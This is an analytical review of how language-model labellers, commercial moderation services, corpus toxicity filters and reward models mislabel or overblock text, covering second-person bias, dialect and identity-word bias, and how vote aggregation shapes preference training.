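Language models are likely to replace human raters, and they make errors too. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compares language model labels with human votes on 1.25 million Civil Comments posts. Most posts had four raters, who read each post without the one it replied to. A post counted as toxic if at least half its raters said so, and 7.6% met that threshold. When Yue and Vance asked Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, the raters' question, it flagged 22%.

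Haiku's false alarms were more common in comments that repeatedly used "you" or a related form such as "your". Among comments the crowd found non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no such word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, judged against the other raters, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

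Two checks make it unlikely that the pattern arises mostly because hurried raters miss rudeness in comments that address someone. Among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting in any way, Haiku's flag rate still rose from 8% to 43%. Yue and Vance also changed only the pronouns in clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels down a thread. Replacing "you" with "they" cut Haiku's flag rate from 28% to 20%, and replacing "they" with "you" in replies that had no "you" raised it from 10% to 15%.

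All seven models tested, which came from several developers, shared the error. When each model flagged about as many comments as the crowd did, it was still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment with four or more second-person words as one with none. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the resulting distortion larger, and so did letting it reason at length before answering.

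That distortion affected a question researchers often ask, whether conversations become more toxic as they go on. Replies deeper in a thread contain the word "you" more often. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply under Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points under the crowd's.

The usual quality check, which compares a labeller with human labels using Cohen's kappa, would not have caught this. Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It pools all comments, so it can't show whether errors are concentrated in one part of the data. Yue and Vance give an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth. A labeller catches 80% of them, but its false-alarm rate starts at 5% and rises one percentage point per level. Its kappa is a respectable 0.58, yet its labels show a rise in toxicity that does not exist. They also prove that, on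 the news comments, a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

The labeller with higher agreement was sometimes more misleading. When asked for ratings from 0 to 100, Haiku had a kappa of 0.31 and Google's Gemma had 0.26, but Haiku's ratings showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's showed a fall similar to the crowd's.

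The human labels in such a comparison also depend on an aggregation choice. When all of a comment's raters vote, replies to toxic comments are 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies. With three raters per comment the ratio is 2.10, and with one it is 1.63. A model can therefore appear to overstate or understate how much toxicity spreads to replies, depending on how many raters voted.

When a classifier is trained on a model's labels, the harm from labelling errors depends on whether the errors correlate with features of the text. Suppose the labelling model flags a share T of toxic texts and a share F of non-toxic texts, regardless of their features. If the crowd finds a share q of similar-looking texts toxic, the trained score is F + (T − F)q. This score rises with q as long as T exceeds F, so these errors compress the range of scores but keep the texts in the same order, and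 a new cut-off can correct for them.

Errors tied to the word "you" can change how comments rank. Haiku caught about 65% of the toxic comments in a sample. Suppose that rate is the same with or without "you". If the crowd rated 70% of a class of comments with no "you" as toxic, the class would get a score of 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.121 = 0.49, where 0.121 is the false-alarm rate. A class with four or more uses of "you" and no toxic comments would get 0.51 from false alarms alone. The example is extreme because it applies average false-alarm rates to every comment, and borderline comments surely draw more false alarms than mild ones. Still, a filter trained this way would tend to overblock people who talk to each other more than people who talk about each other.

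The error may matter less for chatbots. On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than other harmless comments, even when asked each dataset's own question. In a set of conversations between people and chatbots, where most turns address the other party, a second-person word made no difference on average. However, safe turns with three or more such words were flagged more often than those with none.

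### Why a vote among models does not restore dissent

Developers can ask several models and take a vote, as the Qwen team did for part of Qwen3Guard's data. Voting can remove errors that the models make independently. If three models each falsely flag 10% of harmless comments at random, a majority of them falsely flags only 2.8%, but if all three falsely flag the same comments, the majority's rate stays at 10%. For a kind of harmless comment that each model flags 60% of the time, voting raises the rate to 65% even when the models err independently. Since all seven models in Yue and Vance's tests over-flagged "you", a vote among them would keep much of that error.

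Even models that always predicted the crowd's majority label correctly would not recover human dissent. If 40% of people found a comment harmful, every model would label it "harmless", and the record would show a unanimous vote. Averaging the models' votes instead of taking the majority would still give a "harmful" share of zero.

Repeated calls to one model produce a vote count that looks like a panel's, but its spread measures how much the model's answers vary, which can be very little. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label about 60,000 comments a second time, only 2.4% of its flags changed. Five such calls would agree on nearly every comment, including many on which four people had split two to two.

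*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which every label comes from model votes. The system generates images near the boundary of a written safety policy, and three raters, all separate calls to the same model family, judge each one. Their label stands if they are unanimous. Otherwise, each rater sees the others' arguments and votes again, and a jury of three stronger models decides any remaining disagreements by majority vote. The system keeps the individual votes, so later users can see which labels were close.

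On a benchmark of images that a model had misjudged, a classifier missed 24.5% of the unsafe images when it was shown examples from a pool of 50 that the system had selected for disagreement. It missed 29.7% when the examples came from a larger ordinary pool, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

The model votes did less well at predicting where people disagree. Two trained experts labelled 100 images selected for disagreement and 100 ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. They disagreed on 24% of the first set and 17% of the second. With samples this small, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, a developer who sent only the disagreement-selected images for human review would miss the 17% of ordinary images on which the experts disagreed.

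A modest number of human labels can correct a great many model labels. Yue and Vance propose using the model's labels to predict the human ones, having people rate a random sample weighted towards the most informative comments, and correcting the estimate with their ratings. In simulations, a thousand human-labelled comments were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise in toxicity. However, the correction moves the estimate towards the crowd's aggregated label, so a rater outvoted three to one in that label remains outvoted after the correction.

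## What filters overblock and what they leave unprotected

Platforms use a classifier's scores to delete comments, and developers use them to delete training documents. Researchers have measured which kinds of content are misclassified in each case, but they have mostly held the aggregation rule fixed. Their results therefore show whom the errors affect, but seldom whether combining labels by vote caused them.

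### Five moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services that screen text for websites and apps: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation API and Perspective. The audit ran about five million queries between March and August 2024, using posts from four labelled datasets. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements, many of which demean a group without using a slur. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real posts that often work through stereotypes and implication. Civil Comments has longer news comments, and HateXplain has short posts with more explicit hate.

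Each cell below shows the share of harmless posts that the service flagged, followed by the share of hateful posts that it missed.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% / 52% | 13% / 25% | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% |
| Google | 39% / 36% | 50% / 22% | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% / 64% | 32% / 42% | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% / 33% | 9% / 53% | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% |
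| Perspective | 1% / 75% | 22% / 55% | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% |

The services seem to react to wording more than to meaning. On ToxiGen and SBIC, where hate is often implicit, they missed 22% to 75% of it. On HateXplain, where harmless posts share much of their vocabulary with hateful ones, they flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. Google's service missed less hate than most because it flagged a large share of all posts, including harmless ones.

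The table's 33% miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen looks wrong. Half of the test statements were hateful, so a service's accuracy should equal 100% minus the average of its two error rates. That holds for the other four services, but OpenAI's error rates imply an accuracy of 81%, whereas the paper reports 70%. The paper's F1 for OpenAI also fits the lower accuracy. If the reported accuracy and F1 are right, OpenAI missed about 54% of the hateful statements, and Google had the lowest miss rate on ToxiGen.

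Some of the underprotection comes from the cut-off. Given one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen statement at random, Perspective scored the hateful one higher 83% of the time. It flagged only 1% of the harmless statements, so an operator could have lowered the cut-off and caught much more hate with a modest increase in false positives. No cut-off would work well for Google's service on HateXplain, because it scored the hateful post higher only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

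These rates also understate the share of a service's flags that are false in ordinary use, because hateful posts are much rarer there than in the test sets. Suppose 2% of 10,000 comments are hateful and a site uses Amazon's service, which had the lowest combined error on Civil Comments. The service would catch about 184 of the 200 hateful comments and flag about 735 harmless ones, so four in five flags would be false.

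Hartmann and colleagues tested the services only on posts whose label at least three raters had agreed on, which amounts to consensus filtering of the test set. This keeps rater disagreement from affecting the error rates, so the audit isolates the trained classifier and its cut-off, but it leaves out most contested posts. Raters can also agree on a bad label. In the earlier invented example of a comment that demeans a group in terms outsiders overlook, three raters who agree will nearly always agree that it is harmless, so a service that lets the comment through would count as correct.

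### Identity words

A group's name alone can raise a sentence's score. Hartmann and colleagues measured this by replacing a word for a marginalized group with a word for the corresponding dominant group in about 25,700 template sentences and 9,200 sentences from HateXplain, leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. Words for most marginalized groups scored higher than their replacements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ group. Amazon's service penalized words for Muslims and Jews most heavily. Most services tended to score words for Latino people slightly lower than "white".

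Because only one word changes, this experiment isolates spurious word cues better than any comparison of error rates between groups. The cues probably come from sampling. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the neutral identity words had a hate label. A classifier's score tends towards the average label of the texts it can't tell apart, so one that noticed only the identity word would give all of these sentences 0.85. No aggregation rule could prevent that, since the raters may have judged every post correctly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of whom automated moderation protects and silences, credits the same explanation to 2018 research, which found that identity terms become false signals of toxicity when they appear too often in abusive training examples.

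A filter can flag most of the harmless statements about a particular group. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so at least 185 of those it flagged were harmless.

The same mechanism can leave people unprotected. Hartmann and colleagues found that services often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. They suggest the cause is training data with too few hateful examples about these groups. The low scores for words about Latino people fit that explanation, but it is still a guess because most of the companies disclose little about their training data.

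### Reclaimed words and counter-speech

The evidence is thinner for reclaimed words and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate, often by quoting it). Two members of the audit team read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain and sorted them by apparent cause. They agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of about 0.6.

Depending on the service, descriptive statements made up 9 to 35% of the false alarms, and neutral statements that mention a group made up 6 to 27%. Counter-speech (6 to 9%), reclaimed words (0 to 10%), and dialect (1 to 7%) were less common. Among the misses, 19 to 28% were implicit hate. Another 8 to 15% referred to the target by a word the service apparently did not recognize, and in 4 to 9% a pleasant word such as "lucky" or "brave" seems to have lowered the score.

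These are shares of errors, so they are a poor guide to how often a service gets a given kind of content wrong. A service that deleted every reclaimed slur would still show a small share if the datasets contained few of them. Calculating an error rate would also require counting the reclaimed words and counter-speech that the services handled correctly. *Lost in Moderation* concludes that the services overblock both, which may well be true, but its evidence is much weaker for this than for identity words.

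The coders also disagreed with some of the labels, judging 2 to 13% of the supposed false alarms hateful and 7 to 12% of the supposed misses harmless. So even among posts with agreed labels, a noticeable part of the measured error comes from the labels rather than the services.

The audit does not cover guard models, so its rates may not apply to them. For example, language models over-flagged the word "you" in comments, but on average they did not over-flag it in chatbot conversations.

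### Dialect and what raters know

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarizes a 2019 study of racial bias in hate speech data by Sap and colleagues. They found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets, and that classifiers trained on that data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. Raters became significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

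The tweets did not change, so the difference comes from what the raters knew. Part of the overblocking therefore arises before aggregation, because a rater who misreads a tweet casts the wrong vote under any rule. The aggregation rule still affects how much a correction helps. In the earlier invented example, one group member greets another with a reclaimed word. Outsiders flag the comment with probability 0.7, and a majority of three raters labels it harmful 60% of the time. If a note about the dialect lowered the outsiders' rate to 0.5, the mean label would fall from 0.57 to 0.41, and the majority's chance of a harmful label would fall to 37%. With these made-up numbers, the note lowers that chance more than reserving one of the three seats for a group member, which lowered it only to 51%.

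The problem extends beyond one badly run labelling job. The same review describes a second study from 2019, in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. All five classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English. The bias also affects reward models, which score chatbot replies during training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that the reward models they tested matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average when the text was in African American Language, another name for African American English.

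### How a data filter removes documents

When a developer deletes documents that score above a fixed threshold, the amount of text lost depends on the classifier, because score distributions differ between classifiers.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues used Perspective scores to filter C4, a cleaned crawl of the web. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, 0.1 kept 57%, and 0.05 kept 22%. Only 0.6% of the documents score 0.5 or higher, so the strictest threshold deleted about 130 documents for each one that scored at least 0.5.

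Dolma is an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its developers filtered it with FastText classifiers, which are small and quick to run, trained on Jigsaw's public comment data. Sentence scores clustered near 0 and near 1, so any threshold in the middle of the range should remove much the same text. The choice starts to matter close to zero. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the content, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1 to 34.9%. The stricter 0.0004 threshold generally produced better models on standard benchmarks, but the developers chose 0.4 to keep enough text.

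When scores cluster near 0 and 1, moving the threshold can't separate a text that half of all people find harmful from texts that nearly everyone agrees on.

A developer can instead set the cut-off at a quantile of the scores, which fixes the share of documents deleted. The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual language model, drop the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. If 1% of a language's documents are harmful, then even with a perfect classifier this rule deletes four harmless documents for every harmful one. If 10% are harmful, at least half of the harmful documents remain.

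A quantile filter uses only the ranking of documents, so an aggregation rule that stretches or compresses the scores without reordering them has no effect on what the filter deletes. This can happen when a classifier's features determine how many people would object. Under a fixed threshold, the same change in scores could cause the filter to delete far more or far less. When a rule does reorder documents, the quantile filter still deletes 5% of them, but it deletes more of one kind of content and less of another, and a developer who watches only the total won't notice.

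Applying the quantile to each language separately stops a language from losing half its text merely because the classifier scores it higher than other languages. This does not protect dialects, because documents in African American English are filtered with a cut-off set from all English documents together.

### What detoxified models lost in 2021

Two papers from 2021 examined how a language model is affected when developers use a toxicity classifier to clean up its output or training data. Both used models much smaller than current ones, so their exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

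The damage was measured with loss and perplexity, which express how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as unsure about each token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A model with high loss on a dialect is likely to have trouble understanding and writing it.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to detoxify GPT-2: training it further on non-toxic text, two methods of steering it away from toxic text as it wrote, and generating ten answers and keeping the least toxic. They measured perplexity only for the first three, because choosing among finished answers doesn't change the model's predictions. One of the steering methods, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state. It multiplied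 perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English, the variety that white Americans tend to use, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

Xu and colleagues compared tweets in African American English with White-Aligned English equivalents on the same topics. Before detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. With the steering method GeDi at full strength, that ratio was almost 400. The gap in loss grew from about 1.1 to 6.0 per token. At the top of that range, the model is probably close to useless on the dialect. Even at GeDi's default setting, perplexities were nearly infinite, and the team used a setting a hundred times weaker for its main comparison.

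The difference also appeared when crowdworkers compared the original and detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets. The detoxified continuations were less toxic but usually read worse, and quality dropped more for prompts in African American English. When judging which continuation stayed on topic better, raters chose GeDi's only half as often for those prompts as for prompts in White-Aligned English.

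Xu and colleagues blame both raters who misread the dialect and the large number of toxic comments aimed at minorities. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations or vary the aggregation rule. Before training, they removed every comment that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic, because agreement on these was low. They kept comments that 60% of raters had called toxic, although raters disagreed about those just as much as about comments that 40% had called toxic.

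With a large panel, this would discard the invented demeaning comment from earlier, which 26% of raters flag, and keep the invented friendly greeting, which 57% flag, presumably as a toxic example. A contested item stays in the data only if the majority considers it harmful. That should push the classifier towards overblocking, but Xu and colleagues did not train a classifier on the full data for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

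### Filtering the training data instead

Welbl and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on filtered versions of C4 and compared their loss with that of a model trained on the full dataset. Filtering raised the loss on every kind of text they tested, and more so for marginalized groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English (5.53) than on tweets in White-Aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

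Perspective's biases may not explain the whole gap at the strictest threshold, since removing that much data by any method would probably cause some of it. The model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted C4 about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data, and deleting 78% of the documents at random might also hurt rare dialects more than common ones.

A small gap in loss is also weak evidence that a run-time filter treats groups fairly. Suppose a filter lets texts about women through at only a hundredth of their former rate. The loss on such a text rises by at most ln(100), or about 4.6. For a text of 100 tokens, that is 0.046 per token, which looks negligible even though the model has nearly stopped writing about women. Welbl and colleagues prove more generally that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of what the model writes, the loss per token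 on a text of n tokens can't rise by more than −ln(ε)/n.

They also had at least three people rate each text the models produced, and averaged the votes. After strong filtering, most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 were harmless in the raters' judgment. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most heavily filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5. An effective filter removes truly toxic output first, so false alarms make up a growing share of the output that still scores high.

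Perspective's scores were also misleading about differences between dialects. For the most heavily filtered model, Perspective flagged toxic continuations for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of prompts in White-Aligned English. Human raters put average toxicity at 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference within the margins of error.

Welbl and colleagues did not tell their raters about dialect or reclaimed words. They argue that because a language model has no identity, it isn't safe for it to produce reclaimed slurs, even where group members use them harmlessly, though they accept exceptions for some applications. That is a reasonable position on what a chatbot should write, but a poor reason to delete people's own reclaimed speech from the training data, because a model trained on few examples of slurs used as greetings is unlikely to recognize that use in a user's message.

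### Filtered models recognize toxicity less well

Removing toxic text from training data can also leave a model worse at spotting it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile, another large corpus. For some versions, they deleted documents that Perspective scored above a threshold, which ranged from 0.95 down to 0.3. For others, they deleted the least toxic documents. They then trained each model further on the tests, which included three datasets for identifying toxic or hateful text.

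The models trained on less toxic data produced less toxic text but generalized less well. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a survey and test of filtering methods, report that filtering also made models worse at classifying toxicity. Each model got further training on the task before its test, but a few thousand labelled examples apparently didn't make up for what the filter had removed. Welbl and colleagues saw a modest version of the same effect. The F1 of a toxicity classifier built on their language model fell from 0.78 to 0.73 when the underlying model had learned from the most heavily filtered data.

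A data filter can cause underprotection later if someone builds a moderation tool on a model that has seen little abuse. Both experiments vary only the amount of filtering with a single classifier, not who rated the comments behind Perspective or how Jigsaw combined their votes.

Longpre and colleagues also found that documents scored as toxic had higher average quality than the rest, according to a classifier that compares text with sources such as Wikipedia and books. Books had the highest toxicity scores of any source in the Pile. A developer who filters strictly for toxicity may therefore remove a lot of well-written fiction and history along with the abuse.

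### Corpus filters and African American Language

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters that developers use or have proposed for choosing training documents. The test set was web documents that a dialect detector had classed as African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen filters scored the African American Language documents lower on average, so they were more likely to delete those documents.

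That result is limited evidence about harm labels, because only one of the 16 filters is a toxicity filter, the FastText classifier used for Dolma. It was among the 13, but most of the others score whether a text resembles Wikipedia, books or educational material, and were built without raters' votes about harm. Comparing average scores also doesn't give a deletion rate. If a filter removes only the top 1% of scores, two groups with different averages can lose the same share of documents.

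The dialect detector is another weakness. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers check a sample of C4 documents that it had labelled African American Language. Only 31% of the documents it gave a probability of 0.8 to 0.9 contained features of the dialect, and only 23% of those above 0.9 did. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The filter test used a different corpus but the same detector, with a cut-off of 0.8, so some of the 13 filters may have been penalizing junk pages.

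The figures for C4 allow an estimate of actual deletions. C4's makers removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. According to Deas and colleagues' counts, the corpus shrank from 395 million to 365 million documents (about 8%), while documents that the detector classed as African American Language fell from about 447,000 to 281,000 (37%). These deletions isolate the effect of the crudest kind of word cue, because a word list involves no raters, votes or learned scores.

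Some of those deletions were surely justified. The native speakers found more inappropriate and stereotyped texts among the documents that the word list removed than among those it kept. But they agreed very little about which texts these were, with a kappa of 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotyping. Even though all three shared a dialect and a background in linguistics, their majority vote could not settle which texts were inappropriate or stereotyped.

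### Which people disappear from training data

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters by counting the mentions of named people that each one removed from samples of web text. They looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The three toxicity classifiers all removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, but two of them removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. FastText removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men, while Profanity Check removed 0.89% and 0.21%.

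The paper correctly concludes that filtering increases women's underrepresentation, but the effect is small. Women's share of mentions fell from 21.5% to 21.4% after filtering with FastText. With Perspective at a threshold of 0.8, the difference between Western women and Western men almost vanished (0.13% versus 0.11%). Nobody checked whether the deleted sentences were harmful, so the gap doesn't measure overblocking. Among Western women, the occupation that all the harm filters together removed most often was pornographic actor, which suggests that sexual vocabulary accounts for much of the gap.

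The choice of classifier mattered more than these averages suggest. Profanity Check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. Perspective flagged 459 sentences and FastText flagged 2,649, even though both rely on comments that Jigsaw collected. Differences in model design and cut-off can therefore change the amount a filter deletes severalfold, so it is hard to detect the effect of an aggregation rule by comparing finished products.

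Quality filters remove little abusive text. A filter that favoured text resembling Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences but kept at least 90% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. Implicit hate probably gets through toxicity filters as well. If Perspective misses three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful statements in moderation, a data filter that uses it with a high threshold is likely to leave most such statements in the training data.

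### Where the errors fall

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed only one thing, such as an identity word, and the weakest comes from studies that sorted errors into types without counting the correct decisions.

| Content | Usual error | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mentions of gay, Jewish or Muslim people | Overblocking | Strong: changing one word raises scores, though by different amounts across services |
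| African American English | Overblocking, and larger losses in detoxified models | Strong for classifier scores and for the 2021 models; moderate for corpus filters, because the dialect detector is unreliable |
| Reclaimed words | Overblocking | Limited: up to 10% of the false alarms that coders sorted, with no error rate |
| Counter-speech | Overblocking | Limited: 6 to 9% of the false alarms that coders sorted, with no error rate |
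| Implicit hate | Underprotection | Strong: five services missed 22 to 75% of hateful posts in two datasets |
| Hate against disabled, Asian or Latino people | Underprotection | Moderate: high miss rates, but they vary by service and dataset |
| Hate that names its target in unfamiliar terms | Underprotection | Limited: 8 to 15% of the misses that coders sorted, with no error rate |
| Toxic text judged by a model trained on filtered data | Underprotection | Moderate: two sets of experiments agree, both with small models |
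| Sentences that name women | Slightly more frequent removal from training data | Moderate for two of three classifiers; nobody checked how many removals were errors |

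## Reward models trained on split judgements

Filters usually learn from labels on single texts, while most reward models for chatbots learn from raters' choices between two replies. Only the difference between the replies' scores matters, so an aggregation rule can affect which reply scores higher and by how much.

### What a 2 to 1 vote becomes

The usual link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry model. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), a rater prefers A with probability

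P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give A a 50% predicted chance of being preferred over B, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap that matches a given vote split is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's.

Suppose two raters prefer a refusal and one prefers a full answer. If the developer trains the reward model on all three votes, the loss on this pair is lowest when the refusal scores ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than the answer. If the developer records only a win for the refusal, the loss is −log P(refusal beats answer), which keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. Only other training pairs or a penalty on large scores can limit the gap. A 3 to 0 vote recorded as a win has the same effect.

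In practice, similar pairs limit the gap between the two responses' scores, because their majorities sometimes go the other way. If two thirds of all raters in the pool would prefer the refusal, a majority of three raters picks it 74% of the time, and the gap that best fits many such pairs is 1.05. With five raters it is 1.33, nearly twice the gap that matches the individual votes. For a chatbot trained on these scores, doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

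An even number of raters can tie, so the label may not reflect a majority. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines preference data in which two experts rated each item and disagreed on 50.1% of items, so a tie-breaking rule would decide about half of the "majority" labels.

### Splits over refusals

Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements over chatbot replies to matters of taste, and also looked at refusals. They used two public datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of replies with four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each). Raters disagreed about the better reply in 39% of all MultiPref pairs and 24% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting disagreements where nobody had more than a slight preference.

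In a small sample of the MultiPref disagreements, 5% were between a reply that answered and one that refused. One prompt asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one reply refused while the other called it a fascinating question. Another 20% were between two refusals, such as two replies that pushed back on a loaded question in different ways. A harm classifier could label both refusals safe, but a reward model still has to rank them.

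For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on majority labels and another on every vote. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the reply it scored higher in each held-out pair.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on the better reply | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
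| Most raters called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Even after training on every vote, the models produced roughly similar score gaps on pairs that split the raters and pairs on which they agreed. Another type of reward model, which learned to predict aggregated helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, gave agreed pairs an average gap of 1.57 points and split pairs 1.22. Among split pairs, the gap was larger, at 1.34, when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions.

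In a stricter test, a small gap between scores did not identify the strongly contested pairs. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and 0.482 on the two datasets, and those trained on every vote scored 0.438 and 0.489. A developer who sent the pairs with the smallest gaps for human review would therefore find no more contested pairs than by picking at random.

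Training on every vote made the models less confident, apparently about agreed pairs as well as contested ones. When the MultiPref probabilities are converted back into score gaps, the gaps fall by roughly half in both cases, from 1.32 to 0.71 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.32 on ties. The conversion is approximate because the probabilities are averages. A developer could cancel a uniform reduction by choosing a smaller β, and the contested pairs would then be no better protected than before. The HelpSteer2 figures fall by less. The experiment has no separate result for judgements of harm.

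Developers also use language models as judges to compare replies. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, where human raters had split between complying and refusing, the judge usually sided with the raters who wanted an answer, favouring the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals, it preferred those that suggested a solution or professional help to those that plainly stated an inability to comply.

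### Limits of keeping every vote

With enough data, a model trained on every vote should at least narrow the gap on pairs it can identify as divisive. The poor results above may partly come from having only 10,000 to 12,000 pairs per dataset and a handful of votes per pair. Other limits would remain even with unlimited data.

A reward model that gives each reply a single score can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can express a split vote only by shrinking the gap between the two replies' scores. An answer and a refusal get equal scores if raters barely care which one they get, and also if half of them find the answer dangerous and half find the refusal insulting.

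A Gaussian reward model gives each reply a mean score and a standard deviation, which can represent disagreement among raters. The probability that reply A beats reply B is Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)), where m is the mean, s is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. But comparisons alone can't determine the means and standard deviations. For example, two thirds of raters would prefer A if the means differ by 0.61 and both standard deviations are 1, or if the means differ by 6.1 and both standard deviations are 10.

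Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per reply solve this, one for whether the reply meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. They generated these labels from the scores of other reward models or language model judges. The method as tested therefore depends on another model's rating of each reply, which may fail to reflect the same dissent.

Anonymous comparisons can also hide which views people hold. Suppose a borderline request could get a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal. In one population, half the people rank the replies in that order and half in the reverse order. In another, half rank the partial answer first, then the full answer, then the refusal, and the other half reverse that order. Every pair of replies splits 50–50 in both populations, even though the partial answer is everyone's second choice in the first and half the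 people's last choice in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a proof that pairwise votes can't in general identify such types of rater and that rankings of at least three replies are necessary.

### Borda count instead of average value

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions they followed. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, which is each option's average share of the vote against the alternatives. They assume unlimited data, random pairing of replies, and a model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

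An example from their proof has three replies, whose value differs between groups of raters.

| Reply | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Average vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

Reply A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes still gives B the highest score, because B beats C by 90 to 10. The scores are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C, which predict that only 46% of raters prefer A to B, when 60% do. The fit uses every vote, but no three scores can reproduce all three results at once.

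The theorem also covers majority labels if they replace the votes in the calculation, and the aggregation rule can then change which reply ranks first. With a majority of three raters per pair, B still leads, with an average win rate of 66% to A's 65%. With five raters, A leads by 68% to 65%, so training would favour A even though no rater's opinion has changed.

In that example, the larger panel happens to favour the reply with the highest average value. When a minority has much more at stake, it favours the reply with the lower average. Suppose 80% of raters find a joke with a veiled insult 1 point better than a harmless one, and the 20% it insults find it 10 points worse. The insulting joke is 1.2 points worse on average, but a model trained on every vote scores it 1.39 higher, and one trained on five-rater majorities scores it 2.79 higher. Keeping every vote halves the margin but doesn't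 reverse it, because a vote records which reply a rater prefers but not how much the choice matters to them.

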